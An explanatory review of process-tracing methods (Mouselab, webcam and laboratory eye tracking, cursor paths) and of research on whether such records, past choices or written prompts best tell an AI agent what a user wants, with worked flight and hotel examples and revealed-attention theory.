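# Inferring what people want from what they look at before choosing: process-tracing data as a preference signal for AI agents

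## What is process tracing, and how are the records made?

Process tracing is a family of research methods for studying how people choose. Researchers record which facts a person opens before choosing, where they look, how they move the cursor and how long they take. Psychologists developed these methods in the 1970s, mostly to test theories of decision making. The methods may also be useful for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. An agent that books travel or buys groceries has to work out what its user wants, usually from past choices and written instructions alone. A record of how the user arrived at those choices might help it infer more about what the user wants.

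Take a traveller with three flights to choose from. The booking page lays them out as a table, but each cell stays blank until the cursor touches it. Behind the blanks are these facts:

| Flight | Price | Duration | Layover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $310 | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| B | $480 | 7 hours | none |
| C | $290 | 13 hours | 5 hours |

The traveller opens five of the nine cells and books flight A. A logging program would produce something like this:

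| Step | Cell opened | Content | Seconds open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, price | $310 | 0.7 |
| 2 | B, price | $480 | 0.5 |
| 3 | C, price | $290 | 0.6 |
| 4 | C, layover | 5 hours | 0.8 |
| 5 | A, layover | 1 hour | 1.1 |

The flights are *options*, the things a person can choose. Price, duration and layover are *attributes*, the properties on which options differ. A *preference* is a ranking of options by how much the person wants them. It usually reflects trade-offs, such as how many dollars the person would pay to spend an hour less in an airport. A *stated preference* is one the person puts into words, such as "no layovers over three hours", and it may be an instruction to an AI agent. A *revealed preference* is what a person's choices imply they want. *Process data* are any record of what the person did leading up to the choice, here the five rows of the log. Schulte-Mecklenbeck,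 Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, define them as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", which excludes anything the person does after choosing.

*Preference inference* means estimating what a person wants from evidence about them. In the example, the log could keep an agent from misreading the booking, which implies that the traveller prefers A to B. Since B is two hours faster and has no layover, an agent that saw only the booking could conclude that the traveller would not pay $170 extra for a faster, direct flight. But the traveller never opened B's layover or any flight's duration, so they could not have weighed these details. B hardly entered the *consideration set*, the options that a person weighs. The traveller did compare A with C, and paid $20 more to wait one hour instead of five.

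### Boxes that open

The flight table descends from the *information board*, in which each fact is on a card in its own envelope and participants open whichever envelopes they like. *The role of process data in the development and testing* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) credits the board to the decision researcher John Payne. In 1976, Payne also had people think aloud as they searched. The experimenter learned what people looked up, how much and in what order, but not how long they spent on each card.

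The computer version, Mouselab, added timing. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, describe it running on an IBM personal computer with a mouse. A box opens when the cursor enters it and shuts when the cursor leaves, so only one can be open at a time. The program logs the order in which boxes are opened, how long each stays open, the final choice, and the *response time* from the appearance of the table to the choice, which some models use as a sign of how strong a preference is. Payne and his co-authors calculated that a person can move between boxes in under a tenth of a second, and argued that the time people take therefore mainly reflects thinking about where to point.

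The web version, MouselabWEB, has been in use since the summer of 2004, according to MouselabWEB's *Research Applications*. MouselabWEB's *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web* explains that the tool runs in an ordinary browser page, with nothing to install, and records when each box opens and closes. The method also works when information isn't arranged in a grid. *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023) includes a talk by Martijn Willemsen, one of the tool's developers, on a study in which people saw only the titles of recommended films and hovered the cursor over a title to see the poster and details. With twenty films instead of five, people inspected more, found the choice harder and ended up less satisfied. Willemsen argued that a log of clicks alone gives too little insight into what the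 user is thinking.

The same method works on running text. In cursor-revealed reading, the page is masked or blurred except for a small window around the cursor, which the reader moves along the lines. The log gives the *dwell time* for each passage, which is the total time the reader spent looking at it or holding the cursor on it. Researchers have used such windows, as well as webcams, to record people reading answers written by AI models.

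With all these tools, a person can read a cell, remember its content and keep thinking about it while the cursor is elsewhere. *Decision moving window* (Franco-Watkins and Johnson, 2011) gives this as a reason to treat cursor position as an indirect and imperfect measure of attention.

### Eyes, in the laboratory and through a webcam

Eyes move across a page in jumps called *saccades*, resting briefly on one spot between jumps. People take in most visual information during these rests, which are called *fixations*. A laboratory eye tracker shines near-infrared light at the eye, films the reflection from the cornea, and computes the point of gaze from the position of the pupil relative to that reflection (*Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* describes the principle). Before recording, the participant looks at a series of known points so that the software can match eye positions to places on the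 screen. The output is a stream of coordinates, often 500 to 2,000 a second, which software groups into fixations.

Using this stream as a record of thought assumes that the mind starts to process a thing when the eyes land on it, which reading researchers call the eye–mind assumption. People can attend to something without looking at it, but attention and gaze mostly go together for complicated material. Franco-Watkins and Johnson consider the assumption safer for eye movements than for cursor movements.

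An AI agent will rarely have a laboratory eye tracker, but it may have a webcam. Webcam tracking uses no infrared light, so it has no dependable corneal reflection to measure. WebGazer, the most widely used program, finds the face and pupils in the ordinary video image and estimates where on the screen the person is looking. It calibrates itself on mouse clicks, because people tend to look where they click. Its developers reported an average error of 4.17 degrees of visual angle, against roughly 0.5 for a good laboratory device. *Webcams can be used to study eye movements during reading* (Serrano-Carot, Angele and colleagues, 2026) converts these errors into letters of 20-point type on a typical monitor. The laboratory tracker misses by 1.4 letters on average, which usually keeps it inside the right word, while the webcam misses by more than twelve.

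Newer software is more accurate. Belopolsky and Perdreau (2026), in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?*, tested Chiasm, a tracker made by their own company, on 505 people at home with their own computers. Chiasm uses a neural network to predict gaze from a single webcam image. Its mean error was 2.39 centimetres right after calibration, 3.18 on a second set of points, which were plain dots shown for 1.5 seconds each, and 3.77 after a three-minute game that encouraged people to move their heads. Glasses increased the error throughout. Under the same protocol, with 101 people per tracker, WebGazer's error was about twice Chiasm's (4.51 centimetres against 2.18). Chiasm's later errors, both above three centimetres, are more relevant to everyday use, where nobody recalibrates every few minutes. If the rows of the flight table are two centimetres apart, an error of three centimetres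 can cause a look at flight B to be recorded as a look at flight A.

Whether webcam eye tracking is accurate enough depends on the screen layout. *What Shapes Participant Data Quality?* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that webcams give valid measures for large areas of the screen and for sustained fixations. Serrano-Carot and her co-authors cite two attempts to replicate a well-known finding, that listeners look at a cake as soon as they hear "the boy will eat". The attempt with pictures in the four quarters of the screen succeeded. The attempt with smaller pictures, which were not always well separated, failed, and failed again when the researchers used the webcam in the laboratory. Webcams also measure timing less accurately. In one successful replication, the effect appeared about 300 milliseconds later in the webcam data than it had in the laboratory.

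### The path of the hand

Boxes and eye trackers record how people search for information. Koop and Johnson (2011) object in *Response dynamics* that this doesn't show how people weigh it, and propose tracking the hand as it moves towards an answer. The experimenter puts the options far apart on the screen, starts the cursor at a fixed point and records its position, in their case 100 times a second. If a rejected option still attracts the person, the path should bend towards it. The usual measure is the largest distance between the actual path and a straight line to the chosen option. Other measures are the area between the path and that line, the speed of the movement, and the number of times the cursor reverses direction. If a traveller starts towards C and then swerves to A, the cursor path records the change, but the booking and a list of opened cells would not.

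In an earlier study with gambles for gains, Koop and Johnson found that people who chose the safe gamble went straight to it, while people who chose the risky one tended to head for the safe one first. In the 2011 experiment, 44 students drew 100 times from four decks of cards, two of which lost money over time. As the students learned, their paths to the losing decks became more crooked and their paths to the winning decks became straighter. Paths were also more crooked to a deck that had just caused a loss than to one that had just paid out, yet the students chose faster after losses. The path therefore seems to carry information that response time does not. However, several of these differences fell just short of conventional statistical significance, and the idea that a curved path reflects inner competition is a theoretical assumption that the curves alone cannot prove.

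Process tracing also uses spoken reports, pupil size, sweating, facial muscle activity and brain scans. An AI agent is unlikely to get most of these during ordinary computer use, but it can get cursor positions and timings with almost no extra effort.

### From the log to a strategy

Researchers reduce the raw logs to a few measures, the simplest of which can be worked out by hand for the flight example. The traveller opened five of the nine cells, once each, so *re-inspection*, the share of openings that return to a cell already seen, was zero. Dwell time was 1.8 seconds on flight A, 0.5 on B and 1.4 on C. By attribute, it was 1.8 seconds on prices, 1.9 on layovers and zero on durations.

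Order needs a measure of its own. Moving from one cell to the next, a person can stay with the same option and switch attribute, or stay with the same attribute and switch option. Payne's search index compares the two:

search index = (within-option moves − within-attribute moves) / (within-option moves + within-attribute moves)

The index runs from −1, when someone only compares options on one attribute at a time, to +1, when someone only looks through the attributes of one option at a time. Moves that change both option and attribute do not count. The traveller went from A's price to B's price (within attribute), to C's price (within attribute), to C's layover (within option), to A's layover (within attribute). One within-option move and three within-attribute moves give (1 − 3) / 4 = −0.5, a search mostly by attribute.

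The index ignores the shape of the table, a flaw that Böckenholt and Hynan pointed out in 1994, according to a 2011 article by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues. In a table of *n* options and *m* attributes, each cell has *m* − 1 other cells in its option and *n* − 1 in its attribute, so someone who opened cells at random would score around (*m* − *n*) / (*m* + *n* − 2). For three flights and three attributes, that is zero, so a score of −0.5 suggests that the person was comparing flights one attribute at a time. For ten flights and three attributes, it is about −0.64, so even someone opening cells at random would appear to be doing this. Böckenholt and Hynan devised a corrected measure, which had become the preferred one by 2011.

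Researchers care about order because different ways of deciding should leave different traces. In the *weighted additive* strategy, a person scores each option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's importance, adds the results, and takes the option with the highest total. This means reading across one option and then the next, and covering the table evenly. In *satisficing*, a person also goes option by option, but stops early by taking the first one that is good enough on everything. In *elimination by aspects*, a person starts with the most important attribute, drops every option that misses a cutoff, and repeats this with the next attribute until one option is left. A *lexicographic* chooser takes the best option on the most important attribute and looks further only to break a tie. The last two strategies go attribute by attribute and leave parts of the table unopened.

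By these standards, the traveller's log fits elimination by aspects, with B ruled out by a price cutoff of, say, $400 and C by a limit on layovers. It fits a variant of the lexicographic rule equally well, because someone who treats prices within $30 of the cheapest as tied would also drop B, then choose between A and C by layover. Both strategies produce the same log and the same booking, but they treat a new direct flight at $390 differently. The first would keep it because it is under the cutoff, while the second would reject it because it costs $100 more than C. A log narrows down the strategies that could have produced a choice, but often leaves more than one.

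Logs are better at ruling strategies out than at confirming them. For example, the priority heuristic, a step-by-step theory of how people choose between gambles, implies that people should look more often and longer at a gamble's worst outcome than at its best. In 2008, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen found that process data largely contradicted such predictions.

People also change strategies from problem to problem, which makes it harder to infer lasting preferences from those strategies. Payne and colleagues had sixteen students each make 40 choices among four gambles, half of them with a 15-second limit. Under the limit, the students opened an average of 16.7 boxes instead of 35, spent less time on each, and gave a larger share of that time to the most likely outcome. Their search index fell from −0.22 to −0.28, which narrowly missed significance. The same students differed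 much more between types of gamble, with an index of −0.12 when the outcomes were about equally likely and −0.37 when some were far more likely than others. An agent that watched one of them only under time pressure could wrongly infer that the student didn't care about anything they had skipped.

### What the instrument does to the search

Measuring a choice can change it. In their 2017 survey, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues call this *distortion risk* and name three sources: people react to the camera or microphone, the layout of the information pushes them towards a different strategy, and the setting is unlike everyday life. They used their own judgement to rank the instruments by this risk, because nobody has measured it systematically for most of the instruments.

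In 1996 Lohse and Eric Johnson, one of Mouselab's developers, set out to validate Mouselab as a cheaper alternative to eye tracking. They recorded people choosing among apartments and among gambles, using either Mouselab or an eye tracker that left the whole table in view. Results differed significantly on ten measures, including the choice itself. Getting information took longer with the mouse, and Lohse and Johnson concluded that people using it searched more systematically as a result. With the eye tracker, moves within options and moves within attributes were about equally common. Lohse and Johnson had expected eye-tracked participants to search more on every measure, but they covered a smaller share of the table. They may have read some cells with their peripheral vision, which the tracker would have missed. Despite these differences, the mouse and eye measures correlated strongly.

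Franco-Watkins and Joseph Johnson noticed that the comparison between Mouselab and ordinary eye tracking had changed two things at once, because Mouselab both hides the cells and makes people use a mouse to open them. They built a third set-up, the *decision moving window*, which hides the cells but opens each one when the person looks at it. Seventy-one participants used one of the three set-ups to judge which of three films had earned the most, based on four clues about each film, marked plus or minus.

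| Average per choice | Eyes, cells visible | Eyes, cells hidden | Mouse, cells hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds per look | 188 | 289 | 643 |
| Looks at cells | 42 | 49 | 20 |
| Share of cells seen | 77% | 97% | 93% |
| Re-inspection | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Search index | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

By these figures, hiding the cells in Mouselab does make people's search more systematic, as critics usually object. It raises the search index and gets people to open nearly every cell at least once. But most of the slowing that critics also blame on hiding comes from the mouse. Using the mouse also cuts the number of looks by more than half and suppresses repeat looks most of all, which matters because a second or third look may be the best sign of what a person is torn about. Random search in a table of three options and four attributes would score 0.2 on the index, so the 0.17 for visible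 cells is no evidence that people left to themselves search option by option, although Franco-Watkins and Johnson read it that way.

These results call for caution because the moving-window group came from a different university than the other two, and because guessing film revenues is a task with a right answer rather than a matter of taste. Another result is more relevant to an agent that would watch someone for hours. Over six blocks of five choices, mouse users' openings per choice fell from 25 to 15 and their time per opening fell from 923 to 505 milliseconds, while the eye-tracked groups barely changed. Practice or tiredness would explain the drop, but a naive reader of the log would conclude that the person cared less and less about the films.

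Each way of recording what a person looks at has a drawback for an agent's designer. Boxes that open under the cursor record exactly which cell the person saw, but they change how the person searches and perhaps what they choose. A webcam leaves the page unchanged, but its estimate of where the person is looking is off by several centimetres. Laboratory eye trackers avoid both problems, but very few people own one.

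### Three uses of a record

Suppose the traveller closes the page without booking anything. The agent has no choice to learn from, so it would have to infer the traveller's preference from the log. The traveller looked at Flight A longest and last, which might be enough to guess that they preferred it. Researchers can test such guesses by taking cases where they did observe the choice, hiding it, and measuring how often it can be predicted from the log alone.

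If the traveller does book A, that guess is no longer useful, because the agent already has the answer. The log is then useful only if it adds information beyond the choice, as it did when it showed that the traveller had never seen B's layover. A fair test compares a model given both the booking and the log with one given only the booking. Beating chance, or a model given neither, would show little about what the log adds.

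Next month the same traveller needs a different flight, or a hotel, and the agent has to *predict* what they would choose in a situation it has not yet seen. The measure is *out-of-sample accuracy*, the share of correct predictions among choices not used to fit the model. A signal that can stand in for one choice may not predict others. If the traveller looks at flight A in the last second because they have already decided on it, the agent can infer that booking almost perfectly from the look, but the look may not help it predict which hotel they would choose.

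## How well do choices and written instructions already tell an AI agent what someone wants?

A log of a user's search is useful only if it improves on what an agent can already learn from past choices and written instructions. Instructions are easy to get, but people leave things out of them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent buys a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought to mention it. Ellis and Huang ran an experiment to test whether an agent learns more from past choices than from instructions.

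### Thirteen choices against one prompt

Ellis and Huang paid American adults to choose between lotteries in 13 pairs. Each lottery listed sums of money and the probability of winning each one. Two pairs were easy, with one lottery clearly better than the other. Five were hard, mostly because the two lotteries were worth about the same on average, and six tested for known inconsistencies in how people treat risk. Each subject then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries for them, and could look back at their 13 choices while writing. They had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus could depend on a lottery that an agent had picked for them. Finally, subjects made their own choices in 13 new pairs similar to the first set. Ellis and Huang dropped people who had pasted text into their prompts or written nothing informative, which left 267 subjects.

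The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model, each with different information about the subject. Each agent's score was the share of the 13 new choices it predicted correctly.

| What the prediction was based on | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The subject's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
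| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, using a standard risk model instead of Claude | 75% |

Claude predicted 65% of the new choices without knowing anything about the subject, probably because most people choose alike on some of the questions. Giving it a prompt raised accuracy by six points, and giving it the 13 choices instead raised it by nine. The gap between prompts and choices is too consistent to be chance, but it amounts to less than half a question per person.

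The standard model in the last row is expected utility. It multiplies the worth of each prize by its probability and adds up the results. It describes each subject by how much they dislike risk, and allows for random error. Its score did not differ statistically from Claude's, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time, so a newer language model might not get much more out of the same 13 choices. Language models can miss some kinds of preference, though. *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024) found that they learned risk aversion reasonably well from choices but failed to learn disappointment aversion, a dislike of ending up with less than one expected.

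The subjects' prompts seem to have fallen short because of what they contained, since prompts written by Claude closed most of the gap. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects', and used the words "expected" and "value" seven times as often. But Claude's prompts could only contain what the choices had already shown, while a person could in principle write down a preference that none of the 13 questions touched on. AI-written prompts were also not always better, since those written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did no better than the subjects' own when GPT-5.4 used them to make the predictions.

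Two choices worked as well as a prompt if they came from the hard questions or the ones about inconsistency. Two choices from the easy questions did not, presumably because nearly everyone answers them the same way. Asking a user two well-chosen questions could therefore be an easy alternative to collecting process data, which requires recording how the user searches.

Choices had the largest advantage over prompts among people who showed Allais inconsistencies, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose someone prefers a sure prize *M* to an 80% chance of a bigger prize *H*. Under expected utility theory, this means *u*(*M*) > 0.8 × *u*(*H*), where *u* is what a prize is worth to them. Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 × *u*(*M*) > 0.2 × *u*(*H*), so they should also prefer a 25% chance of *M* to a 20% chance of *H*. Many people switch to *H*. Each such inconsistency in a subject's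 first 13 choices was associated with a score 4.1 points lower for the prompt and 2.6 points lower for the choices. Among subjects who showed none, prompts and choices did about equally well. Ellis and Huang suggest that the inconsistent subjects have more complicated preferences, which show in their choices but are hard to put into words.

Subjects also chose which agent should decide for them, the one given their prompt or the one given their choices. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that went on to score higher, which is not significantly better than chance. This may understate how well people can judge, because the two agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so luck strongly affected which one scored higher.

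Claude also had trouble weighing the two sources. When it had both and they pointed to different lotteries, it followed the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 49% for GPT-5.4. The average scores imply that the choices were right in slightly more than half of the cases where Claude's sources conflicted, so Claude followed the prompts too often. An agent that also had a log of the user's search would have a third source to weigh.

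None of these agents had any process data. The subjects could consult five summary statistics for each lottery, such as the average payment and the highest prize, and a log of which ones they read would be a natural addition. On the easy questions, choices alone already predicted 99% of answers, so any gain would have to come from the other eleven questions, where they predicted about 70%. Nobody knows how much higher that could go. If a person picks their favourite of two similar lotteries only 80% of the time, even an agent that knows the favourite will be wrong one time in five. Ellis and Huang never repeated a question exactly, so their data can't show how consistent the subjects were.

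### Instructions from people who misjudge themselves

A short prompt may leave things out, and people may also be wrong about their own priorities. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 office workers pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have an AI draft a reply to. The emails differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. When the participants ranked these four factors afterwards, urgency came first on average, but it had made no difference overall to their choices, where effort mattered most.

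Lai and colleagues then compared three simple rules for predicting the choices. A rule with weights based on the rankings, 40% for urgency and 30% for effort, predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly. Equal weights got 58.9% right, and weights based on the choices, with 55% for effort and none for urgency, got 61.3%. Two problems weaken this evidence. The average ranks of urgency and effort were nearly tied, at 2.06 and 2.18, so weights of 40% and 30% exaggerate the difference. The best rule also had an advantage, because its weights came from the same comparisons it was tested on.

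Lai and colleagues report that people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave while choosing, but in 66% of their reflections at the end. They suspect this is because stressful deadlines are easy to remember, and because "it was urgent" sounds more professional than "I didn't want to do it". But each reflection covered nearly three times as many themes as each reason given while choosing, which could account for most of the rise.

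Even people who know exactly what they want differ in how well they can instruct an agent. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had participants write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota, once as buyer and once as seller. Participants earned more when their agents captured more of the $4,000 between the seller's $18,000 trade-in offer and the $22,000 the buyer would pay at a dealer. Everyone therefore had the same goal, and they could test their prompts as often as they liked, but results still varied widely. Differences in the text of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation, and the participants' measured personal characteristics about 17%, while better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent "machine fluency". If this skill matters this much, agents that rely on prompts will serve some users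 much better than others for reasons unrelated to what those users want.

### Choices that people would take back

An agent could predict every choice correctly and still serve its user badly. Kleinberg et al. (*The Inversion Problem*, 2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to limit how many they ate by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders large bags, then more of them, and the owner ends up eating far more than they want to.

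Kleinberg et al. call this an *inversion problem*. The designer wants to know a mental state, such as a preference, but has to infer it from data on behaviour alone. Kleinberg et al. use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Ellis and Huang's scoring doesn't address the problem, since an agent gets full credit for predicting a choice the subject would regret.

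Kleinberg et al. support their argument with an audit of Facebook, whose Feed algorithm ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States, Feed placed posts by friends of another race lower, even after the auditors accounted for how interested the user was in the content. When asked directly, users valued posts from both groups equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends did not show the same pattern. People choose friends more deliberately than they scroll, and in a laboratory version of the task, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg et al. conclude that Feed had partly learned from automatic reactions that users would not endorse.

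More data of the same kind would help an algorithm predict such reactions but would not show whether people endorse them. Kleinberg et al. compare the problem to sonar, where converting echo times into distances requires a physical model of how sound travels through water. An agent needs a similar model of how wants lead to behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) proposed considering many such models and staying uncertain when several fit the behaviour. In one of its experiments, people saw an agent visit a donut shop more often than other places but did not assume from the visits alone that the agent preferred the shop.

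One suggestion is to compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought. Clicking on an article is nearly automatic, while reading it to the end is less so. If someone clicks on an article but doesn't finish it, the click is probably a poor guide to what they want. Eye tracking has already helped with a related problem in web search, where high-ranked results get extra clicks whatever their quality. It showed that people tend to read results from the top and stop early, so search engines could adjust for those extra clicks.

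Correcting people's choices is also risky, because an apparent mistake may be a matter of taste. Someone who takes a sure prize but gambles when neither option is certain may be confused, or may value certainty. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that algorithms act as "thought partners" that help people work out what they would want on reflection.

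### Preferences that have not formed yet

An agent could also interview its user. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked participants what they wanted to trade, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and their answers went into the instructions for the agents that traded for them. But an interview only works if people know the answers, and Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that they often don't. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can name a size and a budget, but may never have heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe to walk on.

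Saracay and colleagues sort product features into three categories borrowed from economics. People can state a preference about a *search feature*, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples first for an *experience feature*, and they need an explanation for a *credence feature*, such as the type of fabric. In a test with 25 people shopping for an imaginary sweater, every participant asked for examples or an explanation on at least one of ten features. Participants could then state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation.

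CoShop, the benchmark that Saracay and colleagues built on this idea, uses simulated shoppers based on real customers' records of clothes, films and books. Each shopper has a target item that the real customer bought or rated highly, but at first is aware of only a few of the preferences that point to it. The agent can ask questions, show examples and explain features for up to five turns, and then recommends five items. The shopper picks one based only on the preferences they are aware of by then. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it had all the preferences from the start, but when it had to help the shopper discover them, the shopper picked the target 27.6% of the time. None of the five models got above 56% in any of the three catalogues, and none volunteered explanations of technical features.

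Saracay and colleagues gave two of the models the customer's past choices, and both did worse with them. GPT-4.1-mini's average accuracy across the three catalogues was 36% without them and 24% with them. Replacing its descriptions of example items with complete ones raised its accuracy to 46%.

Newer models have replaced the ones in this test, so the scores may be out of date. CoShop also simplifies the problem, because each shopper has a fixed target and only needs to discover it. What real shoppers want may change depending on what they see, so an agent may have no single right answer to find. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes older shopping tools designed with this in mind. They show people options and let them reply with comments such as "I like this but cheaper", so that they work out their preferences as they learn what is available.

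### What a record of looking could add

A log could help most with what people leave out. The traveller who forgot to mention layovers may have checked them on every earlier booking, and an agent with those logs could have asked about layovers before buying the ticket, even if the traveller had no skill at writing prompts. A log can also keep an agent from mistaking ignorance for dislike, as in the flight B example, and economic theory makes that distinction precise.

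It is less clear that a log would correct misjudged priorities. Lai and colleagues' participants may have read every deadline carefully without being swayed by it. Response times might help separate automatic choices from deliberate ones, as Kleinberg et al. recommend, but looks can be automatic too. The owner of the smart pantry may look at the Doritos longer than at anything else on the shelf, but that would not show whether they will regret eating them.

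A log also can't contain a preference about something the person has never come across. The new hiker won't look up lug depth, and even an assistant that watches the whole screen would see only that the hiker skipped it. The agent could learn from this what to explain, but not what the hiker will want after the explanation.

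## What can be inferred in theory from what a person looked at?

A booking alone cannot show whether the traveller rejected the other flights or never saw them. Economists call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind won't settle which is right. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces the point to Block and Marschak, who observed in 1960 that choices reflect both what people like and what they perceive.

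In the extreme case, a person notices only one option on each page and takes it because they have nothing to compare it with. Their choices then depend only on what they noticed, not on what they like. *Revealed Attentional Interference* (2026) points out that this kind of explanation can fit any pattern of choices, whatever the person's preferences. To learn anything about preferences from choices, an observer has to either assume something about attention or record it.

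### Choices that change when an option disappears

*Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) relies on only one assumption, that people go on considering the same options when one they hadn't noticed disappears. This holds for someone who reads only the first page of search results, or who compares only the three cheapest suppliers. It can fail if the disappearance is informative, as when a hotel sells out and people take this as a sign of quality.

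Suppose someone makes these four choices among hotels X, Y and Z:

| Hotels on offer | Choice |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | X |
| X, Y | X |
| Y, Z | Y |
| X, Z | Z |

A person who considered every option and had a fixed ranking could not choose this way, because removing Y, which they had turned down, would not make them switch from X to Z. Under the assumption, the switch means that they had noticed Y, and since they still chose X, they prefer X to Y. These choices don't determine where Z ranks. The person may like Z best but overlook it whenever Y is available, or they may like it least and have missed X in the last choice.

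This inference is possible only when a person's choices are inconsistent. If the choices all fit one ranking, the person may have that ranking or may notice only the things they choose, and the theory provides no way to distinguish these cases. Masatlioglu and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough, and they name eye tracking and the tracking of online shoppers as ways to get the missing information. If a record shows that the person considered Y before taking X, an observer can rank X above Y without having to see what the person chooses when Y is unavailable.

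Without such a record, the method recovers little. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (2022) applied it to experimental data and found that it hardly helped. Also assuming that people always compare at least two options recovered about a third of the rankings one could infer if people considered every option.

Stronger assumptions let an observer infer more about preferences. *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search* (Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang, 2026) shows that choices alone can reveal preferences if people look first at the options they expect to like most and a few further restrictions hold. But different assumptions can lead to different conclusions. *Attention Overload* (Cattaneo, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) assumes that options compete for attention, so adding options never makes a given option more likely to be noticed. In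 one of its examples, people choose *b* 30% of the time from *a*, *b* and *c*, but only 20% of the time once *c* is removed. If people noticed *b* at least as often in the smaller set and preferred it to *a*, its share could not have fallen, so they must prefer *a* to *b*. Under a probabilistic version of Masatlioglu and colleagues' assumption, the fall instead means that people considered *c* when it was available and chose *b* over it, so they prefer *b* to *c*. The same reasoning applied to *c* implies that they prefer *c* to *b*, so these data rule that version out. With less clear-cut data, an agent could reach different conclusions depending on which model it used, without finding a contradiction in either.

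### Choices that change while a person thinks

Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, propose recording how a person's provisional choice changes before they commit. In their basic model, the person examines options one after another and always keeps the best one so far. A switch from Y to X then reveals a preference for X, because the person must have known about Y to have held it. Choices fit the model as long as the switches never contradict each other. Switching from X to Y and back to X violates the model, as does switching from Y to X on one page, from Z to Y on another and from X to Z on a third.

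In a second version, the person satisfices, stopping at the first option that is good enough, so an observer can learn from the options they didn't switch to. If they held Y and kept searching, Y was not good enough. If they still choose Y on another page, they must have looked at every option there and found nothing better.

*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) describes a test in which each option was a sum, such as seven plus three minus two, and was worth its total in dollars. The experimenters therefore knew which option was best, but participants had to work it out. Participants could change their selection at any time for two minutes, and their payment depended on what they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected. They failed to end up with the best option 44% of the time, ranging from 11% with ten short sums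 to 81% with forty long ones.

The vast majority of switches were to a larger amount, and in about 77% of observations, whether people stopped or continued matched a rule of stopping once they had found a good enough amount. Some participants worked down the list and missed good options at the bottom, while others did the short sums first and missed good long ones. The final choices alone don't show any of this, and would be equally consistent with everyone being content with the first sum they looked at. An agent that treated those choices as rankings would have concluded that people often prefer less money to more.

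Paying people for provisional choices might change how they search. The distortion seems small, because a second group, paid only for their final choice, missed the best option 38% of the time and made most of their mistakes in the same kinds of list as the first group. An AI agent can't pay its user this way, but items that a shopper puts in a basket and later swaps for others might provide similar evidence. A look is weaker evidence than a swap, since it shows only that the person knew about the option.

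### When to open a box and when to stop

A model of costly search that the economist Martin Weitzman published in 1979 makes looks more informative. A person faces several closed boxes with prizes of unknown value. Opening a box costs something, and they can keep only one prize. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Information Acquisition*, turned this into a game with three projects:

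| Project | Prize if it wins | Chance of winning | Cost to open | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 100% | none | $1.00 |
| 2 | $21 | 9% | $1 | $9.89 |
| 3 | $10 | 76% | $1 | $8.68 |

The *reservation value* of a closed box is the sure amount *Z* that would make a person indifferent between taking *Z* and paying to open the box while keeping *Z* as a fallback. If the box has prize *V* and winning chance *p*, opening it improves on the fallback by *V* − *Z* with probability *p* and otherwise gains nothing. Setting the expected gain equal to the cost *c* of opening the box gives *p*(*V* − *Z*) = *c*, or *Z* = *V* − *c*/*p*. For project 2, *Z* is 21 − 1/0.09 = 9.89.

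The best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation value, then the next highest, and to stop once the best prize found so far is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed. Here the player should open project 2 first, even though its average prize is only $1.89, compared with $7.60 for project 3. Project 2 is a long shot, but if it fails, the player can still open project 3. A player who started with project 3 and won $10 would no longer find project 2 worth opening.

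An observer can apply this reasoning in reverse. Opening a box shows that the person expected more from it than from the other closed boxes, and enough to justify the effort. Stopping shows that every box still closed had a reservation value below the best prize found so far. The traveller in the flight example never opened a duration. If they searched well, they must have thought that no likely duration would change the booking enough to justify the effort of looking.

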